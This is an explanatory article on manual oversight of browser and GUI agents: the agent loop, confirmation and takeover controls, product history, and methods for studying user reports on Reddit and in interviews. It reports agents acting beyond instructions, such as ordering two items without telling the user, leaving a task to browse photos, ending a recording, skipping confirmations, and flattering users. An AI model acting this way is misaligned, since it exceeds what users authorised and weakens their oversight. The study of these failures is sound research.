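# User experiences and manual oversight of browser and GUI agents

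## How browser agents work and where users step in

A browser agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks on websites for a person by clicking, typing and scrolling. GUI agents, also called computer-use agents, are the wider class and can operate any graphical interface, including desktop programs and phone apps. People use these agents for tasks with many small steps, such as comparing flights, filling in forms or booking a table.

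The idea of browser agents is older than language models. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, trace it back to the interface agents of the 1990s and to CoScripter, a 2008 browser plug-in that let people record their actions as readable scripts and replay them. A recorded script repeats what its owner did, whereas a language-model agent works out the steps afresh from a sentence or two of instruction, so its user cannot know beforehand exactly what it will do. Manual oversight here means everything a user does to keep the agent on course, from limiting the sites it may open to taking back control of the mouse. It is part of what researchers and lawmakers call human oversight. Most research effort has gone into models and benchmarks, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and few researchers have asked how people want to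 interact with these agents.

### The loop

Suppose a user types, "Book a table for four on Friday at seven at the Italian place by the station." The agent works through this request in a repeated cycle. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind the company's first browser agent, divides the cycle into perception, reasoning and action. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's context, the input it uses to generate its next output. The model then generates text about the current screen, the earlier screens and the next step, and outputs an action, such as a click on the date field. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or that the user needs to step in.

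The model operates the browser through a separate program. In OpenAI's current developer guide, the model returns a structured list of actions, such as a left click at x = 405, y = 157 followed by typing a word, and the program executes them and sends back a screenshot. The guide lists only nine actions: click, double click, scroll, type, wait, key press, drag, move and screenshot. An agent asked to book a restaurant table at seven can detect that none is free only when a screenshot shows it, and whatever it does next was not part of the request.

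Besides using screenshots, a browser agent can read a web page as text, through the document object model or DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page) or the accessibility tree (a version meant for screen readers and similar aids). Yun and Jang (2025), in *Interaction-Driven Browsing*, argue that this structure lets browser agents outperform agents that work across a whole desktop. They cite Agent-E, which read the DOM instead of images and completed 73.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. Such an agent can pick out the button labelled "Reserve" without aiming at a point on the screen. However, because the user watches the screen, the user and the agent may be working from different versions of the same page.

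A newer change probably matters more to users who are watching the agent. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs, so that a single call can combine several actions with loops and conditions. The agent could set the date, time and party size in one call before looking at the screen again. OpenAI tells developers to have the model check the screen after a short group of actions, which helps, but users still have less time to step in between clicks.

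### Where the person can act

The user first influences the booking through the wording of the request. In a small trial published by OpenAI, the agent searched a venue-hire site for a London hall. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and suggested checking the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 when the request left those details out. Ten attempts per wording are too few to establish the size of the effect. Still, only someone who already knows the site would think to mention its filters, and that person has less need of the agent. Yun and Jang call the general problem a "gulf of envisioning", in which users state a loose goal and the agent fills in a specific plan that drifts from what they had in mind. The diner, for example, may not have considered whether half past seven would be acceptable.

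Some products show the user a plan before the agent's first click. In the "Manually approve" mode of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks by default for permission to open each new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. If an agent is booking a table for seven o'clock, a user reviewing its plan would catch the wrong restaurant but could not catch that no table is free at that time, because nobody knows that yet.

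Next comes the confirmation request, a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve its next action. In our example it belongs just before the click on "Reserve". Products differ here in ways that a researcher should write down:

- ChatGPT's cloud browser puts the question in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, and the agent then does the clicking.
- In Chrome's auto browse, 9to5Google (2026) reported at its launch, the user has to press the buy button or the post button personally, and so has the real page in view at the decisive moment.
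- Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases at all. If the restaurant wants a deposit, the last step falls to the user whatever the settings.

Whether an agent asks for approval depends partly on its training and partly on the user's settings. OpenAI trained its 2025 model to ask before submitting an order or sending an email, but the model can fail to do so. Besides the manual mode, Anthropic offers "Automatically approve", which replaces most approval requests with an automatic safety check, and "Skip all approvals", which removes that check as well. A few actions, such as granting authorizations, need the user's permission in every mode. The Chrome side panel now starts in the automatic mode, according to Anthropic's introductory page. Anthropic describes the manual mode both as approval before each action and as approval of a plan within which Claude then acts independently,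 so a participant who reports having "approved everything" may have approved each action or only a plan.

While the agent works, the user can also pause or stop it. Chrome's side panel shows each step as it happens and has a stop button. Users can stop a wrong action in time only if they are watching. OpenAI's first agent had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The cloud browser makes it easy not to watch, since a task continues after the user closes the computer and pauses only when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. If the agent accepts a table at nine o'clock instead of seven, the confirmation request may be the diner's only chance to object.

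A stronger form of intervention is takeover, in which the user performs some steps personally and then returns control to the agent, a step called handback. Users typically take over to sign in to the restaurant's website. In *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product since withdrawn, OpenAI explained that the system protected passwords by capturing no screenshots while the user had control. After the handback, the agent tried to continue where it had left off, but OpenAI warned that it might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again. OpenAI has since built a separate sign-in form for its cloud browser that passes the password to the remote browser without showing it to the model, so a routine login no longer needs a full takeover. Cheng and colleagues, who reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight practitioners to map the design choices, also list demonstrating a step to the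 agent and going back to an earlier one as options under user control.

The last step is to check the result. The agent may report that it booked a table for four on Friday, but the restaurant's own confirmation is better evidence. OpenAI advises developers to verify the outcome rather than rely only on the model's final answer. Its practice exercise uses a fictional reservation, with steps to fill in the form, approve the submission and check what the system saved.

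### The products behind the accounts

When people describe "the agent", they mean a particular product at a particular time, and these products have changed quickly. The current run began on October 22, 2024, when Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta for developers. The company called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released a browser agent to ordinary subscribers (*Introducing Operator*, 2025), though at first only to those on the expensive Pro plan in the United States. ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator's functions on July 17, 2025, according to OpenAI's release notes (2025).

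On October 21, 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT (*OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas*, The Express Tribune, 2025). It ran only on macOS, and OpenAI offered its agent mode as a preview to paying users. Google instead added auto browse to its existing Chrome browser in late January 2026. The feature reached Android phones in the United States on August 18, according to *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026). On December 4, Google extended it beyond its two most expensive plans to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

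OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, less than a year after its launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, interpreted the closure as more of a reorganization than a retreat, since OpenAI moved the agent functions into the cloud browser and the ChatGPT desktop app, which has its own browser. Atlas had also trailed Comet, the browser of the search company Perplexity, in the usage figures that PPC Land tracked. OpenAI has also discontinued ChatGPT agent and now directs its users to ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that contains the cloud browser.

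As of December 2026, the main products from the three big American developers are ChatGPT Work, auto browse in Chrome and Claude in Chrome. All three require a paid plan, so the people who can report on them already thought such tools were worth paying for. The product name alone doesn't identify the model someone used. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, it warned in *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of its release notes, that some subscribers might find it in place of another model in their default settings. Anyone collecting user accounts therefore needs the date and settings as well as the product name. The best-documented study of users, by Shuning Zhang and colleagues, first appeared in May 2025, before ChatGPT agent, Atlas or auto browse existed.

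### What a success rate leaves out

Scores rose quickly over the same period. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on full desktop operating systems, Anthropic reported 14.9% in October 2024 and OpenAI reported 38.1% three months later, compared with 72.4% for humans. Greyling reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent* that GPT-5.4 later reached 75%. Higher scores do not necessarily mean that users' troubles are mostly over.

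The test conditions are evidence against that. OpenAI published one of its OSWorld prompts from January 2025, a request to download some lecture slides. The prompt gives the model the computer's password and full authority, and includes the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." By design, the user has none of the points of control in the restaurant example except the wording. Yun and Jang object more generally that many benchmarks assume the user gives one clear instruction and the agent runs once and stops, whereas people often begin with a vague goal and revise it as they browse.

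A success rate counts finished tasks but leaves out most of the user's experience. A ten-minute booking scores the same as a one-minute booking, and the score doesn't measure whether the user spent that time watching the screen. It also leaves out the work of fixing mistakes. A run that ends with "no table available" and a run that reserves the wrong evening both count as failures, but someone has to call the restaurant to fix the wrong booking. Sometimes users can't take over when the agent needs help. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes prompts to take over manually that were useless because the interface had frozen.

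Users' worry about agents is harder to measure, but it is reasonable. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls the feature experimental and holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. If an agent succeeds three times in four and a user gives it twenty tasks in a day, the limit on Google's AI Pro plan, about five will fail. The user doesn't know which five, so all twenty need checking. A better agent would leave fewer failures to repair, but users would check less only if they could tell the good runs from the bad ones or decided to stop looking. OpenAI suggests that developers compare designs on task success, time, number of model turns, recovery from unexpected events and compliance with permission rules, but none of these measures the user's effort.

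Researchers have four sources of evidence on how people use and oversee browser agents. Public posts, on forums such as Reddit, show what people chose to write about an agent without a researcher asking. Interviews let researchers ask about one incident at length, including what the person expected and what they did afterwards. In observed sessions, researchers watch people work with an agent, or with a human playing one, as Cheng and colleagues did with 20 participants, and record each intervention as it happens. In experiments, researchers give different groups different controls or expose them to different agent errors, then compare what they notice and do.

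## Collecting and screening public posts

Public-post analysis means collecting what people write on open forums and sorting it systematically. People write these accounts unprompted, often soon after the event, and researchers can gather hundreds of them in little more than the time it takes to read them. But researchers usually don't know who wrote a post or whether the writer experienced what it describes.

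*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) collected Reddit posts about agents going wrong and screened them by hand, while *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) gathered more than a million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw and used a language model to sort them. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, carries out tasks requested through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can access the user's files and accounts, so it can do much more than browse the web.

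The study by Zhang and colleagues exists in two versions. The preprint of May 2025 addresses researchers in computer-supported cooperative work. The same six authors then published a 19-page article at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, under the shorter title *Characterizing Unintended Consequences of GUI Agents For Web Browsing*. The counts discussed below (1,850 posts found, 221 kept, 9,370 comments) come from the preprint. Authors often screen again or recount during peer review, so the CHI article may report different counts, and anyone citing it should use the numbers it reports.

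### Choosing the forum

Reddit is a site of topic forums, called subreddits, where people post, comment and vote. It suits this work because its threads are public and searchable and its users often write at length. Researchers can search a few relevant subreddits or the whole site. Zhang and colleagues searched the whole site because they found that forums such as r/Operator and r/aiagents alone were not representative or comprehensive enough. This makes sense because a person whose agent botched a hotel booking might well complain in a travel forum.

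Although the search was wide, all but 58 of the 221 posts that Zhang and colleagues kept came from nine AI subreddits named in the preprint. Of these, 44 came from r/OpenAI and 42 from r/ClaudeAI, together 39% of all the posts kept. Another 21 came from r/singularity, 18 from r/LocalLLaMA (for people who run models on their own machines) and 14 from a forum about AI agents. People in these forums follow model releases and compare token costs. Someone who found an agent in a browser menu, tried it twice and gave up probably posted elsewhere or not at all.

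A researcher who wants that person has to look in app-store reviews or the support forums of banks and airlines, and accept shorter texts. Staying with the enthusiasts also has merit, because they push the agents harder, notice more, and can usually say which product and settings they were using. A study that does so should describe its population as enthusiasts.

### Choosing the search terms

Zhang and colleagues searched for "Operator", "Computer Use", "UI-TARS", "mistake", "fault" and "ai agent", alone and in combination. The first three terms name OpenAI's first browser agent, Anthropic's computer-use feature and an open-source agent from ByteDance. "Operator" is also an ordinary English word, which probably explains many of the irrelevant posts they had to remove.

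The search terms "mistake" and "fault" favored posts about problems, and the screening did too, because the study was about unintended consequences. If the agent books the table for the diner who asked for four at seven, and the diner writes "Operator got us a table in four minutes", the product name will find the post but the screening will remove it. A post headed "Operator's mistake cost me a deposit" matches two terms and passes the screening. People also describe problems in other words, such as saying that the agent "got stuck" or "ordered two of them", and these posts may never come up if they name no listed product and use neither "mistake" nor "fault".

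There is still a decent argument for using search terms like "mistake" and "fault" if the aim is to catalogue the ways agents go wrong. Failures make up an unknown share of posts about agents, and a team that reads every post by hand has limited time. These terms help it find more failures per hour of reading. They do harm only when someone later treats the collection as representative of ordinary use. Recording which term found each post is a simple precaution. The preprint gives no counts by term, so a reader cannot tell whether "fault" found five posts or a hundred.

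Ma and colleagues searched only for the agent's name, "openclaw", and its two earlier names, "clawdbot" and "moltbot", so their search terms did not favour good or bad experiences. In 54.6% of the 73,093 posts they analysed, the model judged that something the writer cared about, such as privacy or reliability, had been respected. Zhang and colleagues could not have found this because their design excluded posts about smooth runs.

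Searching by product name also ties the collection to a few products. Of the 14 people Zhang and colleagues later interviewed, six had used GLM PC or GLM Agent, and three had used Manus. None of these names was a search term, though the term "ai agent" may have found some posts about them. Half of the 12 interviewees who named their software had used none of the three products named in the search.

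Researchers should also fix the dates of the search and publish them, because a complaint without a date is hard to use when products appear and vanish within a year. Ma and colleagues collected posts from January 31, 2026, when the OpenClaw name was adopted, to April 26, 2026, when they last retrieved posts. Zhang and colleagues report no date window. Readers have to infer that posts by Operator users must fall within about four months, since Operator came out in January 2025 and the preprint in May.

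### Screening

Zhang and colleagues screened the titles and content of all 1,850 posts, excluded 1,629, and kept 221, or 12%. They excluded posts unrelated to GUI agents and "a few" posts about agents that described no unintended consequence, such as introductions to a product's functions, but they don't give the number for each reason. They also don't say how many people screened each post or how often the screeners disagreed. A second person could have re-read 200 of the rejected posts in a day or so to estimate how many had been excluded by mistake.

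The preprint screened posts for whether they related to the unintended consequences of GUI agents, but not for whether the writer had used one. Its sample therefore mixes reports of what an agent did with worries about what one might do. For example, the section on observed failures includes one poster's fear that an agent could hallucinate and wipe a disk. Such fears are worth studying because they affect whether people use these tools and how closely they watch them. But they are a different kind of evidence from reports, and separating the two is much easier during screening than afterwards.

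Ma and colleagues did separate them. Their first screen sorted every post into one of three groups:

- first-person experience, meaning the author's own use or attempted use, a problem the author ran into, a request for help with it, or agent behaviour the author saw directly
- second-hand observation, meaning an opinion or concern that does not rest on the author's own use
- too thin or unclear to judge

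Only the first-person group passed this screen, which left 187,479 of the 1,100,308 posts and comments, or 17%. A second pass checked whether the text showed that something the writer valued was at stake, and at what part of the agent, which left 73,797. Removing posts whose value did not fit the study's list left 73,093 for analysis, less than 7% of those collected.

A million posts are too many for a team to read, so a language model screened them. On a pilot set of 50 posts, the model had a precision of 0.90, meaning that about one in ten of the posts it kept did not belong. Its recall was 0.78, meaning that it missed more than one in five first-person posts. Ma and colleagues warn that they did not draw the 50 posts at random and that the figures are therefore weak evidence about the whole corpus. Fifty posts are also very few for checking a decision that removed over 900,000. The team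 would have learned far more from a random sample of a few hundred rejected posts.

The second pass had the side effect of removing uneventful use from this study as well, even though the study's search terms were neutral. The instructions to the model give the example of someone who writes that they are developing custom skills for clients. This is first-person use, but it doesn't count because the writer doesn't say that anything is going well or badly. People seldom post about uneventful use of an agent, and the screening tends to remove the posts they do write.

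### Posts that sell something

Screening for first-person accounts can let advertising through, because advertisers also write in the first person. 404 Media, an independent news site, reported in 2024 on a company whose bot-controlled accounts promoted products in replies all over Reddit. The company promised in its sales pitch that many of the replies would get "lots of upvotes". Redditors call this astroturfing, the practice of artificially boosting a product inside a community. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a biohacking forum say that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy covertly spammed it so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts.

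Forums about AI agents look like a natural target for disguised advertising, since their readers are choosing between paid products. Two quotations in the OpenClaw study may be examples. In one, a writer says that running a small software business used to take eight hours a week and now takes 45 minutes, and ends with "Run Lobster (OpenClaw) runs the rest." In the other, a writer describes failing to install OpenClaw three times, giving up, and moving to the same service, again written as "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". Both read like testimonials and write the commercial service's name in the same odd way. Happy customers sometimes write like this too, so the wording alone doesn't show who wrote them.

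Ma and colleagues instruct the model to discard product introductions, promotions and shared links as too thin, "unless they contain a specific evaluation or value concern". That exception lets in advertisements that tell a story about failed installations and regained hours, because such a story contains a specific, favorable evaluation. The paper describes no further check for commercial accounts, and its limitations section does not mention promotional or automated posts.

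The two quotations are among 24 that the authors chose from 240 excerpts they read closely, one for each sub-theme of the study. One illustrates the finding that users gained time, and the other illustrates the finding that installation puts people off. Promotional posts could inflate both the praise and the complaints, because anyone selling a ready-made version of a free program has reason to say that the program saves time and that installing it is off-putting. But both findings rest on many posts that name no service, and nothing suggests that advertisements make up a large part of the 73,093 posts. The authors could quickly count the posts that contain the words "Run Lobster" and rerun the main counts without them.

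Outsiders can do much less, because the released research materials leave out the verbatim text, and the research team removed usernames, links and timestamps to protect the posters. Before removing account names, researchers should therefore check the age of accounts that mention a paid product, whether those accounts mention anything else, and whether the same phrases appear under several names. Upvotes can't replace this check. Zhang and colleagues report that their 221 posts had 25,366 likes in total, which is evidence that people saw the posts but says little about whether they were true.

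Machine-written text is a harder problem, and neither study reports a screen for it. A bot may invent an experience, or a person may have a real one and ask a chatbot to tidy up the English. Excluding every post that sounds machine-written would also discard these real experiences, and would probably affect people writing in a foreign language most. It seems better to judge posts by their content than by their style, because details such as the task, the date, the version and what the agent did next give a researcher something to check.

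### Duplicates, and one story told many times

Neither study describes a step for removing duplicates. The simplest duplicates are posts that one author put in several subreddits. Software finds these easily by comparing texts, and the researcher can then count them as one account while keeping all the comments, since different forums respond differently. It is harder to notice when two people are describing the same event. Zhang and colleagues attribute one episode, in which an agent kept picking the wrong columns in a Google spreadsheet, to two posts, P7 and P32. Two users may have had the same trouble, one person may have posted twice, or both posts may have been discussing the same published demonstration.

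Two stories in the preprint show that this last possibility is real. In one, an agent left a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The preprint attributes this story to posts P9 and P142 and treats it as a sign of "a complete loss of task focus". In the other, attributed to interviewee I9, an agent clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost.

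Both stories also appear in Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which the company published to accompany the launch of its computer-use feature. It describes them as "amusing errors" that Claude made while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch. The page is undated but refers to "today's launch", and Anthropic announced the feature on October 22, 2024, about seven months before the preprint. Seventeen consecutive words of the Yellowstone sentence are identical in the two texts, as are fourteen words of the sentence about the recording. The preprint also keeps the original pronoun, saying that the agent took a break from "our coding demo", where "our" can only sensibly mean Anthropic's.

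So Anthropic's page confirms that these things happened, that the agent was Claude, and that the developer's own staff were recording it at the time. It doesn't show how the sentences reached the preprint. The Yellowstone posters may simply have quoted or pasted the announcement, as others did. The Memo's *Special edition*, a newsletter issue about the launch, reprinted the Yellowstone sentence word for word but left out the recording.

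The recording is more puzzling, because it is supposed to come from an interview. The only experience the preprint lists for I9 is with GLM Agent, which is not an Anthropic product. I9 may have retold a story read online, or the authors may have attached the wrong label to a note. I9 could also have had a similar accident, but then it would be strange for the authors' paraphrase to match a company web page for fourteen words. Only the authors, who have the transcript, can settle this. Until they do, neither story should count as something a user experienced.

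Losing the recording weakens the study as a whole only to a limited extent, because other people in it also describe agents doing things they had not asked for. But the passage on destructive actions now contains only one reported event, in which an agent ordered two items without telling the user, and two posters' fears about deleted files.

The tracing took no special skill, and a research team can do the same for every vivid story it plans to print. It can search for the most distinctive phrase in quotation marks and look for the earliest dated copy. It can then check whether the person had used the product in the story, and whether the "we" and "our" fit the supposed speaker. If the account is in a post, the team can also read the whole thread, since someone else has often asked the poster for a source. Vivid stories need these checks more than dull ones because people are more likely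 to copy them.

### What counts as one account

Researchers studying Reddit first have to choose what to count, which could be a post together with its thread, a single comment, a person, or an incident. Zhang and colleagues chose the post. Their 221 posts had 9,370 comments, but they report results by post because most comments in a thread discuss the same topic, and because it made annotation easier. One advantage of this choice is that forty people agreeing under one complaint are reacting to a single story, and counting each of them would give the most popular threads too much weight. The posts averaged 42 comments with a standard deviation of 65, so some threads were far longer than most.

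A label such as P142 may cover a whole conversation, though it seems to refer to one person. The preprint uses that label for both the Yellowstone story, which came from Anthropic, and a first-hand complaint about how fast an agent used up tokens. Its findings cite P3 eight times, under seven headings, for complaints about invented contact details, wrong flight dates and slow scrolling, and for a refusal to use an agent without privacy guarantees. P3 may be one person or a poster and several commenters, and readers can't tell which.

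Ma and colleagues instead treated every post and comment as a separate unit. Comments made up 96% of what they collected, so this choice affected most of the dataset. It avoids combining several people's views into one data point, but someone who comments thirty times can be counted thirty times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no stable author identifiers, so every percentage in their study describes posts and comments, not users. A team can avoid this problem by replacing each username with a random code before analysis, which hides the name but still shows which posts came from the same account.

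For unexpected actions and failed supervision, the most useful unit is probably the incident, which is one thing an agent did to one user on one occasion. One post may contain several incidents, and several posts may describe the same one, so someone has to read the posts closely to tell them apart. Doing this by hand is feasible for 221 threads but not for a million comments. As a compromise, a team can code by post but store the thread, coded author and incident number for each entry, so that others can recount later. Whichever unit a team picks, the number of posts does not measure how often agents fail.

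### Protecting the people who posted

Zhang and colleagues gave their 14 interviewees a consent form and the right to withdraw at any time. As is normal, the people who wrote the 221 posts got neither, and most of them presumably don't know they are in a study. The university's ethics board approved the research, and the researchers say they followed Reddit's terms of service and disclosed no personal data or user profiles. For Ma and colleagues' study, the board granted an exemption from further review because the study used public posts and involved no contact with the people who wrote them.

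Approval of this sort settles whether a study may go ahead, but not how it should quote posts. Both studies quote posts verbatim, and searching for a distinctive sentence is often enough to find the post, the username and the person's other posts. Leaving out the name then protects very little. *Studying Reddit* (2021), by Proferes and colleagues, and *Remember the Human* (2024), by Fiesler and colleagues, review research on Reddit and discuss such questions at length.

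Posts about agents can expose security weaknesses, because people describe their set-up to explain what went wrong. They may mention the files an agent can open, the accounts it is logged in to, or, as one poster quoted by Ma and colleagues did, a configuration file that anyone on the same system can read. Others mention their employer's data or what they spend. Someone who posts these details in a forum with a few hundred readers has accepted some exposure, but a conference paper may bring them to different readers. The risk of someone exploiting a weakness is a greater concern here than embarrassment.

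To protect posters' privacy, Ma and colleagues quoted only short excerpts, checked them for identifying details, removed usernames, links, timestamps and community names, and kept the verbatim text out of their released materials. A stricter method is to paraphrase each quotation and then search for the paraphrase to check that it doesn't lead back to the post. Asking permission is stricter still and works for a handful of quotations, though some posters will have left the site and others may not welcome a message from a stranger.

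However, paraphrasing a post can make it impossible to trace. Readers can trace the Yellowstone story to Anthropic only because Zhang and colleagues kept the original wording. Had they rewritten it as "an agent abandoned its task to browse holiday pictures", readers would always have taken it for a user's experience. A team can avoid this problem by tracing and checking the stories while it still has the exact words, links and account names, then paraphrasing only for publication. It can keep the original details in a restricted file that a reviewer can ask to see. It can also publish which stories it managed to trace without harming the posters.

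Researchers also have to decide how to handle deleted posts. The instructions in the OpenClaw study exclude deleted fragments because they contain too little to use. This leaves out posts that their authors deleted before collection, but not those deleted later. Before publication, a team can check its chosen quotations again and drop any that have disappeared. This takes about an hour for a few dozen quotations.

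## Interviewing people who have used agents

Suppose the diner posts on Reddit, "Asked for a table at seven, got one at nine. Never again." A reader can't tell whether the agent asked before it booked, whether the diner was watching, or what the diner did about it, but an interviewer can ask the diner about all three.

For *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), one researcher reconstructed 30 public incidents with coding agents as timelines. Each timeline covered what the person expected and handed over, what the agent did, how the person noticed, the recovery, and any change in working habits. Although the researcher chose incidents that could be reconstructed in detail, the public reports often skipped steps, which the researcher left as unknown.

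An interviewer can ask about steps that people leave out of their accounts, such as what they were doing while the agent worked, how they found out that a restaurant booking was wrong, and why they rang the restaurant instead of telling the agent to fix it. Questions about reasons probably matter most for research on oversight, because people seldom explain in a post why they took over or why they didn't step in.

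### From recruitment to transcript

Zhang and colleagues added interviews to their Reddit study because they suspected that the posts were biased and that the format encouraged short answers. For two weeks they advertised on Reddit, on Xiaohongshu (a Chinese social network) and on the messaging app WeChat. They screened people for experience with GUI agents and chose 14, none of them from the Reddit sample. Twelve were men. Four were students, and most of the others had technical or managerial jobs, such as software engineer, product manager or chief information officer.

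The researchers asked each participant to use their agent again briefly, then interviewed them one to one by video call for 30 to 40 minutes. The protocol has 21 numbered questions, several of which contain two or three more, which leaves about 100 seconds for each numbered question, too little to describe one incident properly. In a semi-structured interview the interviewer can drop questions to make room, but the preprint doesn't report which questions each person answered. If only two people mention a privacy problem, readers can't tell whether the other twelve had none or ran out of time.

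Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe the same steps more fully. They interviewed 17 developers about supervising coding agents. They started with professional contacts and asked for further names (snowball sampling). They used a questionnaire to select only people who used agents at work at least weekly, then screened again with the opening interview questions, which ruled out one person. The interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers recorded them on video, transcribed them with software, and paid each participant $40.

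In describing their interviews, Zhang and colleagues don't mention recording, transcription, payment or language. Two of the three recruitment channels were Chinese, so some of the English quotations are probably translations, and a word like "frustrating" may be the translator's choice. A team that translates quotations should keep the original next to the translation, check every quotation against the recording, and store it with the speaker's code, the product and the approximate date. With such records, it would be quick to check whether interviewee I9 really told the story that matches Anthropic's launch page.

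Interviews can be done by email as well as live. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed people whose agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Six were interviewed by video, four by email, and one by both. The email interviews took several rounds of messages over two days to four weeks. Email gives people time to look up what their agent did, but it also lets them polish their account.

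### Wording the questions

Early in their protocol, Zhang and colleagues ask, "Could you describe a recent task you completed using a GUI Agent in detail?" This is a good opening because it asks about one recent event and doesn't suggest that anything went wrong. Its only flaw is the word "completed", which steers people away from tasks they abandoned.

The main question comes a little later: "Have you ever encountered any unexpected behavior from a GUI Agent?" People can easily answer no, and the interviewer asks those who answer yes for the most memorable instance. The next three questions are about failed tasks, misleading information and privacy or security problems. The question after those is leading: "Which of these unexpected behaviors had the most significant impact on you?"

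By this point the interviewer assumes that there were several such behaviors and that at least one had a significant impact. The example consequences are all harms, such as lost time, lost money and privacy breaches, although interviewers gave examples only to people who wanted clarification. A polite participant with only one small surprise to report may well exaggerate it. It would be better to follow each incident immediately with "What, if anything, happened as a result?" and then "Did you do anything differently the next time?" The researcher can rank the incidents later.

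Under the protocol, interviewers also ask participants whether they discovered the reason for the behavior, and suggest causes such as configuration errors or limited model capabilities. Most users have no way of knowing the cause, so many of the answers will be guesses. As part of the same question, interviewers ask how participants found out, which helps separate guesses from knowledge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues avoided leading developers in one respect by letting them explain what "oversight" meant to them instead of defining it. But they asked what people do before, during and after a run, and they acknowledge that their findings follow the same division as a result. Their interview guide also asks developers to describe "the types of interventions you make", which presupposes that they make some. Most participants still said that they rarely watched the agent at work, which deserves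 extra weight because the wording of the question could have encouraged the opposite answer.

### What people forget, and what they pick up from the interviewer

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared the failures that users recall when asked an open question with those they recognize from a description. They first asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 types that the researchers had found on Reddit. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. For each of the 23 types, at least one participant had. Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter or apologize too much, 13 had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it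 in answer to the open question.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that recall is a poor guide to experience. They are probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the problem. They asked each person for one instance, and 36 instances would cover only about 18 of the 23 types on average, even if every type were equally likely to come up. People asked for a single failure presumably also choose a serious one, and flattery is rarely serious. The scenarios may overcount experiences, since people easily recognize themselves in a plausible story. Still, an interviewer who asks only one open question will miss a lot.

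One remedy is the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks about particular events instead of general habits. In a careful version described in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), researchers spent most of each interview on the most memorable things teachers had done to shape students' use of AI, and told them that failures were as welcome as successes. They discussed actual assignments and exam questions to draw out detail, and named no AI tools until the teacher did, to avoid priming the answers. Memorable events are rarely typical, but asking about the most recent task as well as the worst one takes five minutes and partly corrects for this.

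A better remedy, when possible, is to replay a recording or go through the agent's log together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs among the information that can clarify why an incident happened. In our example, a log would show whether the agent asked before taking the nine o'clock table, but not what the diner thought at the time. People who watch a replay also tend to explain their behavior with hindsight, so the interviewer should hear the story first, then replay the session and note how the account changes. Participants also need a chance to review the recording alone beforehand, because it may show private messages or account details.

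Zhang and colleagues had participants use their agents again to refresh their memory of unintended consequences. This takes little effort and probably helps people remember. But agents change from month to month, and a participant may mix up a failure from the new session with one from months earlier. Participants who knew what the study was about may also have looked for faults. Asking about past incidents before the new session, and asking when each one happened, would solve most of the problem.

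A sensible order for an interview is to ask an open question, discuss a particular incident, review the recording if there is one, and finish with a checklist of known problems. The transcript should show which answers came before the checklist.

### Volunteers, and questions taken from Reddit

Advertisements about AI agents mostly attract people who like talking about them, and drawing at random from the volunteers doesn't change this. Mittal and colleagues randomly invited 120 of 273 eligible people, and the 73 who took part rated their frequency of agent use at 4.73 out of 5 on average. Nearly half worked in software engineering. Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted heavy users but had not planned to recruit so many from their own company. Twelve of their 17 participants worked there, because developers elsewhere were bound by confidentiality agreements or reluctant to discuss their work.

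A team that wants to interview ordinary users has to reserve places for them. It can use the screening questionnaire to ask whether people still use an agent, and hold, say, a third of the places for those who tried one and stopped. Participants can often name a colleague or relative who gave up, so snowball sampling can recruit these people as well as enthusiasts.

Zhang and colleagues based their interview questions on the Reddit findings and asked participants whether the same things had happened to them. If posters complain about wrong purchases and interviewees say they had the same problem when asked, the agreement is partly a product of the design. The published questions lessen this problem because they cover broad topics, such as failed tasks, rather than particular complaints. Starting from the posts was also reasonable because the stated aim was to get people to elaborate. However,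 the posts and interviews are not independent sources of evidence.

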